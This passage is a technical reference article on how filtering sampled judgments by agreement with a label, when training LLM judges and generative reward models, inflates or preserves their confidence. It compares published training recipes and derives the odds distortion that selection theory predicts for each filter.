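# How rejection-sampled training data distorts the calibration of learned evaluators

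## Learned evaluators, rejection sampling and calibration

A learned evaluator, or judge, is a language model trained to grade or compare other models' answers. Judges rank systems on leaderboards and label training data. They are also called generative reward models when their grades serve as rewards for training another model. A common way to train a judge is to sample many judgments from a model, discard those that disagree with a known label, and train on the rest. This procedure is meant to improve accuracy, but it also changes how confident the judge is in its decisions and which kinds of cases it learns from, neither of which accuracy measures.

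### What a judge does

Most judges compare two answers to the same question. Many are based on the prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which Lambert (2026) reproduces in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model must compare the two answers, briefly explain the comparison, and end with a fixed marker for the first answer, the second, or a tie. The explanation is the critique, the marker is the verdict, and together they make one judgment.

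*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." An off-the-shelf model chose B, citing its detail. A judge that Mahan and colleagues had trained on sampled critiques correctly chose A, citing the user's request for two species and B's list of three.

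Neither verdict shows how close the call was. Suppose a judge runs ten times on the ocean pair and picks A seven times and B three times. Someone who sees only one of those runs can't tell how confident the judge is, and several uses of judges depend on that confidence.

One use of a judge's confidence is deciding which verdicts to accept. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that searches the web when it is uncertain and, if that does not help, abstains and flags the case for human review. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, pass doubtful cases to a stronger model instead. Their cheap judge, JEV, decided 69% of 1,610 held-out pairs itself and sent the rest to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. This works only to the extent that the cheap judge's mistakes are among its low-confidence verdicts.

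Confidence can also be used to weight votes. In a small test on eight classification tasks, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) drew 16 outputs per prompt from GPT-4.1-nano and weighted each by its stated confidence. The weighted vote beat a plain majority vote. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) weights judges rather than outputs, using the log-odds of each judge's accuracy on labelled cases, so a judge that gets 90 of 100 cases right has about eleven times the weight of one that gets 55 right.

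The use with the most at stake is probably the training reward. Mahan and colleagues show that, under the standard model of preferences, the reward for an answer relative to a reference answer is the log-odds of the probability *p* that the judge prefers it:

$$\text{reward} = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This function is steep near certainty. A probability of 0.7 gives a reward of 0.85, 0.9 gives 2.20, and 0.99 gives 4.60. If the calibrated probability for the ocean pair is 0.7 but the judge outputs 0.99, the model in training receives more than five times the reward it should.

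### Rejection fine-tuning

Rejection fine-tuning produces training data for a judge in four steps.

1. Take a case with a known label. For the ocean pair, that is the question, the two answers and the label A.
2. Sample several judgments from a model, with enough randomness that they differ. Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more samples per prompt as typical of successful implementations, at temperatures (the setting that controls randomness) between 0.7 and 1.0.
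3. Check each verdict against the label and discard the judgments that miss. This rule is the match filter. Some recipes add a too-easy filter, which drops the whole case if every sample matched.
4. Fine-tune a model on the survivors, so that it learns to reproduce the critique and the verdict token by token.

The term "rejection sampling" comes from computational statistics, where it means drawing samples from a distribution that is easy to sample from and accepting or rejecting each one so that the accepted samples follow a distribution that is harder to sample from. In Lambert's general version, a reward model ranks the samples. For judges, comparing the samples with the label can replace this ranking.

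Write *P(r, v | x)* for the probability that the model produces critique *r* and verdict *v* on case *x*, and *y* for the label. The share of samples that match the label is the pass rate. After the match filter, the training data for that case follow

$$P_{\text{kept}}(r,v \mid x) = \frac{P(r,v \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[v=y]}{\text{pass rate}(x)}$$

where the indicator **1**[*v*=*y*] is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. On the ocean pair the pass rate is 0.7. Seven judgments survive, all seven end in A, and the training text no longer shows that the model was split.

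The procedure was first used on models that answer questions. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a 6-billion-parameter model write step-by-step rationales, kept those that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the loop. They assumed that rationales with right answers are better rationales. The loop gets no training signal from questions the model fails, so for those they put the correct answer in the prompt, asked for a rationale that reaches it, and removed the hint before training. They called this rationalization, though hinted sampling is a plainer name. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, applied a simpler version to school mathematics and called it rejection sampling fine-tuning. They sampled 100 solutions per question, dropped the wrong ones, and kept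 one solution for each distinct list of equations. This raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on the GSM8K test of word problems from 35.9% to 41.7%, and to 49.3% with solutions pooled from several models. Mahan and colleagues then used STaR's loop to train judges, with the preferred answer as the label.

The match filter is a much weaker test of a critique than of a mathematical solution. A bad solution to a word problem seldom reaches the right number by luck, but a blind guess passes one time in five on the five-option questions that Zelikman and colleagues used, and one time in two on a pairwise verdict. Some of the critiques that pass the filter will therefore contain poor reasoning that happened to reach the correct verdict.

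### Calibration and discrimination

A judge is calibrated if, among the verdicts it gives with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* agree with the label. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that miscalibration in neural networks could worsen even as classification error fell. A gain in accuracy from rejection fine-tuning therefore does not show whether calibration improved or worsened.

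Take ten verdicts from an imaginary judge, seven of them right.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. With one bin per row:

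$$\text{ECE} = 0.5\,|0.80-0.9| + 0.3\,|0.67-0.8| + 0.2\,|0.50-0.6| = 0.11$$

The judge is overconfident by 11 points on average.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right verdict and 0.81 for a wrong one. The squared differences for the ten verdicts add up to 2.09, so the score is 0.209.

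Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The seven right and three wrong verdicts form 21 pairs. The right verdict has higher confidence in 10 of them and ties in 7, so the AUROC is 13.5/21, or 0.64, compared with 0.5 for chance.

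Now let the same judge report other numbers for the same ten verdicts.

| What the judge reports | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8 or 0.6, as above | 0.11 | 0.209 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 every time | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 every time | 0.29 | 0.294 | 0.50 |
| 0.80, 0.67 or 0.50 instead of 0.9, 0.8 or 0.6 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.64 |

The constant 0.7, the base rate of right verdicts, has zero calibration error but does not help identify the three mistakes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make the same point with a model that always reports 0.7, and add that ECE depends on the choice of bins. The Brier score is harder to game because only the true frequencies minimise it. But it combines calibration and discrimination, so in the table an informative but overconfident judge scores almost the same as the constant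 guess. Diagnosing a judge's errors requires at least ECE and AUROC.

The last row matters for any repair. Relabelling 0.9 as 0.80, and so on down, removes the calibration error without changing the ranking. Someone with a few labelled cases can do this after training. Relabelling a constant 0.99 as 0.7 also removes the calibration error, but the result is the constant guess, with an AUROC still at 0.50. Relabelling can therefore repair the damage if filtering only inflates confidence, but if filtering flattens it, that signal no longer contains the information needed to restore the ranking.

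### Three readings of a judge's confidence

There are three common ways to measure a judge's confidence, and they can give different values. Everything above assumes a single value.

Repeated sampling runs the judge many times on one case and uses the share of verdicts that agree as the confidence estimate. On the ocean pair, if seven out of ten verdicts favor A, the estimate for A is 0.7. Each sample requires a full judgment.

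The verdict token is cheaper. After the judge has written one critique, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) takes the total for the tokens that express one verdict and divides it by the total for both verdicts. A single sampled verdict is a one-bit version of this number. The relation to repeated sampling is

$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(v \mid x, r)$$

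Repeated sampling estimates the left side. The token probability is *P(v | x, r)*, where *r* is the one critique the judge wrote. If that critique argues for A, the verdict A is almost certain, and its token probability may be 0.99 even though three in ten critiques would have argued for B.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this sharpening. When GPT-4o ranked pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, the standard deviation of its verdict distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without a critique and 0.002 when it wrote a critique first. They attribute the narrower spread to the model committing to one line of reasoning. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, report token probabilities above 0.999 when judges answer in a structured format.

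The third reading is a number that the judge states in words, such as "85% sure". Some commercial models leave little choice because they don't return token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude models have never returned them and that Gemini stopped with version 3.1 Pro. Stated numbers have a poor reputation from older models, but Hsiao finds that with a suitable prompt they now work better on subjective tasks than token-based scores from recent GPT models.

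Two readings of a judge's confidence can differ widely. In *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B's token probability had an ECE of 0.239 and an AUROC of 0.658 on MT-Bench. Its stated confidence had a better ECE, 0.146, but an AUROC of 0.497. It was closer to the judge's actual accuracy on average but, much like the constant guess, did not help identify the judge's errors.

Filtering may well act on the three readings differently. What follows is inference from the procedure; it does not rest on measurements of judges.

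Agreement between samples is the most vulnerable to distortion. When samples split 7 to 3 in favour of A, the match filter keeps only the seven judgments for A, and training on them pushes the model to argue for A every time. That improves its judgments of the ocean pair, but it is a problem if the model also becomes one-sided on new cases, including those where its favoured side is wrong.

Training can raise the token probability less, because after a critique it is often already near 1. The filtered data contain no critiques that led to a wrong verdict, so the model is never trained on a case where it should have been uncertain at the last token.

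When a judge states its confidence as a number, the match filter checks only the verdict. If the ten toy verdicts were training samples with their confidences written out, the seven that passed the filter would have an average confidence of 0.83, up from 0.81 for all ten, and the wrong verdict at 0.9 would be removed. The model would learn to copy the stated confidences without training on a case where one was too high. Many judges never write a confidence during training, so any effect of the filter on the confidence they state later is indirect.

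### Two senses of coverage

"Coverage" has two meanings in work on judges. One is data coverage, the range of cases that remain in the training set after filtering. Suppose a developer starts with 500 pairs of chat answers and 500 pairs of computer programs. No sampled verdict matches the label on 200 of the program pairs, so the match filter removes them. Every sampled verdict matches on 300 of the chat pairs, so a filter for easy cases removes those too. The judge then trains on 200 chat pairs and 300 program pairs. This is half the original data, with a higher share of programs and without the hardest program pairs.

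Selective coverage is the share of cases a finished judge may decide alone while its error rate stays under a set limit. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a chain of judges that starts with a cheap model and moves to a stronger one when confidence is low. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots, the chain decided 79.1% of cases and abstained on the rest. It agreed with people on more than 80% of the cases it decided.

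Selective coverage depends on discrimination. With a limit of 20% errors, the toy judge can keep its five verdicts at 0.9, one of which is wrong, so it decides half the cases. The judge that reports 0.7 every time is perfectly calibrated, but it has to accept all ten verdicts or none. Accepting all would mean 30% errors, so its selective coverage is zero.

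## What published training recipes keep and discard

Published recipes for training judges keep only the sampled judgments that match the reference verdict. They differ in which model writes the judgments, how many it writes per case, what counts as a match, and what happens to cases where every sample was right or every sample was wrong. These choices determine how much expressed doubt remains in the training text. Developers describe them fairly fully but mostly report results on accuracy.

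### The two filters in DeepSeek-GRM

DeepSeek-GRM is a 27-billion-parameter judge that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek built on Google's Gemma-2. Its recipe combines both filters with hinted sampling. The judge writes criteria suited to the question, critiques the answers against them, and scores each answer from 1 to 10 instead of naming a winner (Liu, Wang and colleagues, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, 2025).

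Before the recipe, Liu and colleagues ran a small test in which GPT-4o wrote criteria and scores four times per case, and they kept the criteria whose scores agreed with the label. With these criteria in its prompt, an off-the-shelf Gemma-2-27B got 68.0% of the hard chat cases in RewardBench right, compared with 64.0% using its own criteria and 59.1% using none. They appear to have selected the criteria using the labels of the test cases themselves, so some of the gain may come from criteria that revealed the answer.

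For the training data, a larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote three judgments per case. Two rules then decided what stayed.

1. A judgment stays only if the labelled best answer has a strictly higher score than every other answer. When there is just one answer to grade, its score must equal the label, which is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.
2. The whole case goes if all three judgments pass the first rule.

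A case therefore contributes one or two of these judgments. The filtered set held 186,000 judgments, which Liu and colleagues mixed with 1.07 million general instruction examples.

A worked example from the paper, in which the finished judge is tested, shows what the match filter would do. The judge compares two programs for a variant of the Tribonacci sequence, and the second is labelled as better. Three samples gave the two programs scores of 8 and 8, 5 and 9, and 7 and 10. If these had been training samples, the filter would have discarded the tie as a miss and kept the other two. The gap between a judge's two scores is a natural sign of its confidence, and the filter removes every judgment on two answers in which that gap is zero, so the training set has no example of a judge rating two answers as equally good.

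Three samples are also weak evidence that a case is easy. On the ocean pair, seven judgments in ten match the label, so all three samples match with probability 0.7³, or 0.34. The filter would therefore discard the pair as too easy about a third of the time. It measures difficulty for DeepSeek-V2.5, not for the smaller Gemma model that learns from the data.

### Hinted sampling and its shortcuts

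For some cases, DeepSeek-V2.5 rarely produced a judgment that matched the label in three attempts. Liu and colleagues therefore added hinted sampling, which names the best answer in the prompt, and kept the judgments that matched. For cases from HelpSteer2, a human preference dataset, the hint included how strongly the annotators preferred the better answer.

The too-easy filter does not apply to hinted judgments. Liu and colleagues describe drawing one hinted judgment for each case, which suggests that a case dropped as too easy could return to the training data with a hinted judgment. If so, the filter lowers the weight of easy cases without removing them.

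The hinted critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. For example, a critique of two solutions to an algebra problem might call the hinted solution correct without checking the algebra. The match filter can't catch this because it checks only the scores, and the hint has already supplied the right winner. Hinting could also affect confidence, since a hinted judgment may be firmly worded in favor of an answer that the same model rejected in all three attempts without the hint.

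### What the ablations removed

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the recipe by leaving them out. The scores below are the judge's average accuracy over four sets of benchmark cases, using greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely next token).

| Training data for the judge | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 68.8 |
| Without hinted judgments | 68.0 |
| Without unhinted judgments | 67.4 |
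| Without either | 66.1 |
| Without general instruction data | 63.3 |

Both kinds of judgment helped, and the unhinted ones helped slightly more. Liu and colleagues suspect that the shortcuts explain the 0.6-point difference, but it is small and the two sets may differ in size. The general instruction data, which contain no filtered judgments, mattered most.

In the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, the judge wrote new judgments and received a reward of 1 for a match and −1 for a miss. This stage raised accuracy from 68.8 to 69.9. Reinforcement learning without earlier training on filtered judgments still reached 68.7.

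All of these runs keep the filter and remove judgments that had already passed it, so their scores show that the filtered data helped, not that filtering improved the data. The missing comparison is a run trained on all three judgments per case, right and wrong. The closest substitute is CLoud, a rival design that Liu and colleagues rebuilt on the same Gemma model and trained on unfiltered critiques by DeepSeek-V2.5. It scored 68.7, compared with 68.8 for rejection fine-tuning. But CLoud produces its score with a separate numerical output layer trained on preference labels, so the similar scores don't show whether the filter helped.

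### Other definitions of a match

The recipe most similar to DeepSeek-GRM's comes from robotics. *EQA-RM* (Chen, Tan and Chen, 2025) trains a 2-billion-parameter judge to grade agents that answer questions about a home from video, such as whether the chairs are tucked into the table. The labels are scores from 0 to 10, which Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned with access to the correct answer and people then checked. An auxiliary model samples judgments of each case without seeing the correct answer. A judgment passes if its score is within a set tolerance of the label, and the recipe discards any case in which every judgment passes.

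With a tolerance just under 2 points, this filter accepts scores of 5, 6 and 7 for a label of 6, so the training set keeps some of the spread in the auxiliary model's scores that an exact match would remove. The tolerance also means that a case can count as too easy even if the samples disagree about the exact score.

*Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge from the Chinese company Meituan that grades solutions to hard mathematics problems from 0 to 4. A cut-off of 2 turns the grade into correct or incorrect. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, generated the training judgments, and Zhou and colleagues kept those that agreed with the label. The filtered set included 38,917 judgments of single solutions. A further 25,706 judgments compared two answers, for a more general version of the judge.

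Libra's comparison prompt offers five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one answer, through a tie, to "significantly better" for the other, which form a rough scale of confidence. If the filter checks only which answer won, it treats "significantly better" on a close pair the same as "slightly better", and the judge learns to copy both.

### Cases that are always right or always wrong

A match filter used alone removes a case only when none of the sampled judgments match the known label. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), Wang, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta built answer pairs whose labels they knew in advance. A model answered a user's question, then answered an altered version of it, and the second answer served as the worse reply to the original. They sampled 15 judgments per pair from the judge, kept one matching judgment at random, and dropped the pair if there was none. They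 also balanced the set so that the better answer appeared equally often in positions A and B.

When only one judgment is kept per case, a pair with 15 matches out of 15 and a pair with one match out of 15 each contribute one judgment, and the training text does not distinguish them. The match filter alone does not have this side effect.

*CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) weights the cases differently. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct generates eight candidate judgments per case, and the loss function averages over those that match the correct verdict. If all the matching judgments enter training, a case supplies eight examples when the generator always gets it right but only one when it gets it right once. Training then gives far more weight to cases that are easy for the generator, whereas DeepSeek-GRM filters out cases that are too easy.

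Only one recipe trains the judge itself on wrong judgments, although Liu and colleagues reuse theirs for a meta reward model that picks which votes to count. In *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) used that recipe to build a judge called Con-J. They drew eight judgments per case from Qwen2-7B-Instruct and paired right ones with wrong ones, up to four pairs per case. They then trained the same model on the pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the right judgment relative to the wrong one.

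When all eight judgments favour the same answer, repeated sampling yields no pair. Ye and colleagues then prompt the model twice, once with the correct answer as a hint and once with the wrong answer, and pair the results. This keeps the easiest and hardest cases, but the contrast in them is artificial. On a case that the model always gets right, the wrong half of the pair is an argument it would not have made without the hint.

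| Judge | Who writes the judgments | What is kept per case | If every sample is right | If every sample is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, no hint | DeepSeek-V2.5 | 1 or 2 matching judgments out of 3 | Case drops out | Case drops out |
| DeepSeek-GRM, with hint | DeepSeek-V2.5, told the best answer | 1 judgment, if it matches | Case can return | Case can return |
| EQA-RM | An auxiliary model | Judgments with a score near the label | Case drops out | Case drops out |
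| Self-Taught Evaluator | Mixtral at first, then the judge itself | 1 random match out of 15 | 1 judgment stays | Case drops out |
| Con-J | The model that becomes the judge | Up to 4 right–wrong pairs from 8 samples, plus 1 hinted pair | Hinted pair only | Hinted pair only |
| CompassJudger-2 | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Matching judgments out of 8 | Case stays | Case drops out |
| Libra | DeepSeek-R1 | Matching judgments | Case stays | Case drops out |

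As the second column shows, the judge in most rows learns from another model, so the filter removes signs of the teacher's uncertainty rather than the judge's own. A case on which DeepSeek-R1 always agrees with the label may still be uncertain for the smaller Qwen2.5-32B that learns from it. Only Con-J, and the Self-Taught Evaluator after its first round, are trained on their own filtered output.

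### How much the filtered data helped

The accuracy gain from training on filtered judgments alone varies widely. In EQA-RM, accuracy (the share of scores within 2 points of the label) fell from 33.1% for the base model to 31.7%, although the typical size of the score errors shrank slightly. Chen and colleagues think that the small training set, drawn from fewer than 700 cases, mainly taught the output format. The filtered stage still helped later reinforcement learning with the full reward, which reached 42.5% accuracy after it and only 32.1% without it.

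When Ye and colleagues trained Con-J only on the right judgments, without DPO, accuracy rose by between 0.8 and 1.8 points across creative writing, mathematics and code. Training with DPO on contrasting pairs raised it by 18.8, 21.6 and 8.4 points over the untrained model. They argue that imitation picks up whatever right judgments have in common, such as the phrase "answer 1 has logical errors", without learning when the phrase applies. Removing hints lowered accuracy in creative writing from 72.4% to 61.3%.

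The Self-Taught Evaluator is a clear counterexample, showing that plain imitation of filtered judgments can work well, at least for a large model with a large supply of pairs. One round of training on matching judgments raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 75.4% to 83.9% on RewardBench, and five rounds to 88.3%. Each round started again from the original Llama model, so the later gains came from better judgments rather than longer training.

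### What the results reveal about confidence

The main results for these judges are accuracy, agreement with people, the size of score errors, and counts of right and wrong verdicts. They don't include expected calibration error or a Brier score. Liu and colleagues report one ROC-AUC, on a benchmark of mistakes in single answers, where DeepSeek-GRM scored 72.2% and an off-the-shelf Gemma-2-27B scored 65.8%. Unlike the AUROC defined earlier, this figure measures how well the judge's scores rank good answers above faulty ones, not the judge's confidence in its verdicts.

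The accuracy ablations can't show whether the evaluator is calibrated, because under greedy decoding a correct verdict counts the same whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.99.

Voting gives a little more information, because it helps only when samples disagree. If each sample has a 60% chance of being right on some case, a majority of seven is right 71% of the time. Adding up DeepSeek-GRM's scores over eight samples improved accuracy by 1.5 points after rejection fine-tuning (67.8 to 69.3) and by 2.7 points after reinforcement learning (67.9 to 70.6). So the judge's samples still varied after filtering, and the variation was useful.

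These gains look larger than they are because the baseline is a single random sample at temperature 0.5, which does worse than greedy decoding. Compared with greedy decoding, voting added only 0.5 points after rejection fine-tuning and 0.7 after reinforcement learning. Some of the gain may also come from breaking ties, since two answers with equal scores in one sample seldom have equal totals over eight samples. There is no voting result for the same model trained without filtered judgments, so the figures can't show whether filtering reduced the variation.

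Another of Liu and colleagues' comparison models, a judge that names a winner instead of giving scores, provides a better clue about discrimination. It went through the same two training stages. Voting over eight samples raised its accuracy from 67.0 to 67.6, and weighting the votes by token probability raised it to 68.1. The weights should not have helped if its token probabilities had been no higher on right verdicts than on wrong ones. The half-point gain from weighting is weak evidence, but it suggests that training on filtered judgments does not completely erase the signal in the token probabilities.

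Wang and colleagues tested the Self-Taught Evaluator on HelpSteer2 response pairs in both orders, which provides a check on the stability of its verdicts. Over five rounds of training, average accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, and the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 56.5% to 60.6%. A verdict that flips with the order is right once and wrong once, so the share of pairs that flip is twice the gap between the two figures, or 18% before training and 21% after. Training made the judge more accurate but not more consistent. This counts against the idea that filtering simply makes a judge's verdicts rigid, though a judge can flip with the order and still give both verdicts with high confidence.

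Con-J's critique was also often a better guide to doubtful cases than its verdict alone. When the critique supported the verdict poorly, Con-J was right 59.9% of the time, against 85.0% overall. GPT-4o rated the critiques as less consistent with the verdicts as training continued and accuracy rose.

On a benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, the mathematics version of Libra was right 78% of the time when it accepted a solution and 87% when it rejected one. To be calibrated, it would therefore have to be less confident, on average, when it accepts a solution than when it rejects one. Zhou and colleagues applied reinforcement learning after the filtered stage, so the asymmetry can't be attributed to the filter. DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the training judgments, had a wider gap, with 73% for acceptances and 88% for rejections.

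CompassJudger-2 is the one recipe whose training objective acts directly on the probability of the verdict. Besides imitating the matching judgments, it adds a margin loss at the verdict token:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 10 - \log P(\text{right verdict}) + \log P(\text{wrong verdict})\bigr)$$

The loss reaches zero only when the right verdict is *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues chose it because it raised average accuracy from 69.9 to 72.1, with most of the gain coming from one benchmark. It requires the same odds for every training case, whether close or clear. If those odds carried over to new cases, a calibrated judge would make about one mistake in 22,000 verdicts, but the 7-billion-parameter CompassJudger-2 gets only 63% of the cases in JudgeBench right.

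## What selection theory predicts for the judge's confidence

Developers have mostly not measured how their filters affect a judge's confidence, but statistical theory predicts part of the effect. A match filter keeps a judgment only if it agrees with the label, and statisticians have long studied samples chosen by outcome in this way. Their results imply that keeping every matching judgment raises a calibrated confidence of 0.90 to 0.988. Other filters change it less, and one leaves it unchanged. These figures assume an idealised judge, and some of the effects reverse when the judge can't tell easy cases from hard ones.

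### Samples chosen by outcome

*Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) describes a dataset of 303,814 pairs of countries, each observed for one year, of which only 1,042 were at war. To save effort, a researcher could keep all the wars and an equal number of randomly chosen peaceful pairs. This would keep only one peaceful pair in 291, so the odds of war in the sample would be 291 times the true odds. A pair with a true risk of 1% would appear to have a risk of about 75%.

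On the scale of log-odds, this error is a constant:

$$\text{log-odds in the sample} = \text{true log-odds} + \log\frac{\text{share of wars kept}}{\text{share of peaceful pairs kept}}$$

The last term is 5.67 for every pair. A researcher who knows how common war is can subtract this term from the fitted model's intercept to recover the true risks.

Several fields found versions of this result. Economists call the design choice-based sampling, which means selecting people by the choices they have made (Hosek, 1979, *An introduction to estimation with choice-based sample data*). *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples* (Manski and Lerman, 1977) gives an estimator that weights the observations to restore the true proportions. In epidemiology, case-control studies compare people who have a disease with people who don't. *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control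 Studies* (Prentice and Pyke, 1979) shows that ordinary logistic regression can estimate odds ratios from such data as if they had been collected by following people forward in time.

In fraud detection, genuine transactions vastly outnumber fraudulent ones, so developers often discard some of the genuine ones at random. If they keep a fraction β of them, a true fraud probability *p* becomes *p*/(*p* + β(1 − *p*)), according to Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?* With one genuine transaction in ten kept, a 2% risk of fraud becomes 17%, and the log-odds rise by 2.3 whatever the true risk.

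The shift is constant only if selection depends on the outcome and nothing else. King and Zeng warn about comparing liver cancer patients at a hospital with a random sample of healthy people. The patients have also sought medical care, and no single correction to the intercept removes that difference. Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, treated such bias as an omitted-variable problem, because a regression on the selected sample lacks a term for how the selection worked.

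The match filter has the same complication as the hospital study. Whether a judgment survives depends on both the label and how the sampling model tends to vote on that case. The shift in log-odds therefore varies from case to case.

Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, show that in general, if the chance of keeping an observation depends on both the case *x* and its label, the log-odds of a positive label at *x* shift by the log of the ratio between the chance of keeping a positive and the chance of keeping a negative. They used this to shrink large datasets. A rough first model predicts each label, and each observation is kept with a probability equal to the model's error on it, so surprising labels are more likely to stay. If the first model is accurate, both labels are equally likely at every *x* in the remaining data, so a case with a probability of 0.90 drops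 to 0.50. To undo the shift, they add the first model's log-odds to those of the model fitted to the remaining data.

A match filter does the opposite of that rule. It keeps the labels that the sampling model predicted and discards the rest, so it pushes the log-odds away from zero.

### The odds formula for a judge

The derivation below is this reference's own. It applies Fithian and Hastie's formula to a judge, and it is not a published result.

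Suppose the sampling model outputs A with probability *q* on a certain kind of case and is calibrated, so a fraction *q* of these cases have the label A. A sampled judgment then matches the label with probability *m*, which is *q* if the label is A and 1 − *q* if the label is B.

In 1,000 cases like the ocean pair, with *q* = 0.7, the label is A on 700 and B on 300. The model writes four judgments per case, and the filter keeps every judgment that matches the label.

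- The 700 cases labelled A yield 2,800 judgments, of which 70% match. The filter keeps 1,960, all ending in A.
- The 300 cases labelled B yield 1,200 judgments, of which 30% match. The filter keeps 360, all ending in B.

A wins in 84.5% of these 2,320 training judgments. The only sign of uncertainty left in the data comes from similar cases labeled B, and the filter leaves fewer of those because the model seldom chooses B on cases of this kind.

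Other filters keep different numbers of judgments. Write *w(m)* for the average number that a filter keeps from a case with match probability *m*. Any constant factor cancels out, so only the relative size matters. Cases labelled A make up a fraction *q* of the total and contribute *w(q)* each, while cases labelled B make up 1 − *q* and contribute *w*(1 − *q*) each. The judge therefore learns

$$\text{learned odds} = \frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{w(q)}{w(1-q)}$$

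The first factor is the true odds and the second is the distortion. In this model, a filter causes no distortion if it keeps as many judgments from a case labelled B as from a similar case labelled A.

### Four filters compared

The table applies the formula to four filters with four samples per case. The top row is a baseline in which every case contributes its label exactly once, regardless of the samples.

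| What training keeps | *w(m)* | Kept from 1,000 cases at 0.70 (A / B) | 0.70 becomes | 0.90 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every label once, no filter | 1 | 700 / 300 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| All matches | *m* | 1,960 / 360 | 0.845 | 0.988 |
| All matches, except on too-easy cases | *m*(1 − *m*³) | 1,288 / 350 | 0.786 | 0.956 |
| One match per case | 1 − (1 − *m*)⁴ | 694 / 228 | 0.753 | 0.963 |
| One match per case, mixed cases only | 1 − *m*⁴ − (1 − *m*)⁴ | 526 / 226 | 0.700 | 0.900 |

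Keeping all matches distorts confidence the most. Its distortion factor is *q*/(1 − *q*), which equals the true odds, so the learned odds are the true odds squared and the log-odds double. For example, odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1. Sampling more judgments per case doesn't help, because the numbers kept from both kinds of case grow by the same factor.

The too-easy filter, which drops cases where every sample matches the label, partly offsets this distortion. At *q* = 0.9, all four samples match on 66% of the cases labelled A but on only 0.01% of those labelled B, so the filter removes mostly A labels and moves the odds back toward their true value. The distortion factor cannot exceed *N* − 1, where *N* is the number of samples, so with four samples the odds can at most triple. With three, as in DeepSeek-GRM, they can at most double, and a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.940.

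Keeping one match per case preserves calibration well on close calls but poorly on clear ones. If the judge chooses A with probability 0.90 and the label is B, all four samples miss the label 66% of the time, and the case adds nothing to the training data. More samples make such losses rarer. With the 15 samples used for the Self-Taught Evaluator, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.919 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.701.

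Extra samples have the opposite effect on the too-easy filter. A larger set of judgments is less often unanimous, so the filter removes fewer cases. With ten samples, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.980 when training drops too-easy cases and keeps all other matches, compared with 0.933 when it keeps one match per case. Increasing the number of samples could therefore make one recipe better calibrated and another worse.

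Keeping one matching sample from each mixed case leaves the judge's confidence unchanged. A case is mixed when its samples disagree with each other, which does not depend on the label, so the filter removes the same share of A cases and B cases at each value of *q*. However, it discards a lot of data, including two thirds of the cases at *q* = 0.90.

Hinted sampling partly corrects the distortion, unlike the too-easy filter. Suppose every case also contributes one judgment written with the label in the prompt, and all of these pass the match filter. At *q* = 0.9, cases labelled A then contribute an average of 1.98 judgments instead of 0.98, and cases labelled B contribute 1.40 instead of 0.40. The distortion factor falls from 2.44 to 1.41, and the learned confidence falls from 0.956 to about 0.927. This happens because a hinted judgment adds the label to the training data whether or not the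 model would have chosen it without the hint. In this respect, the hints in DeepSeek-GRM's recipe should help calibration, even if they lead the model to take shortcuts in its critiques.

### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

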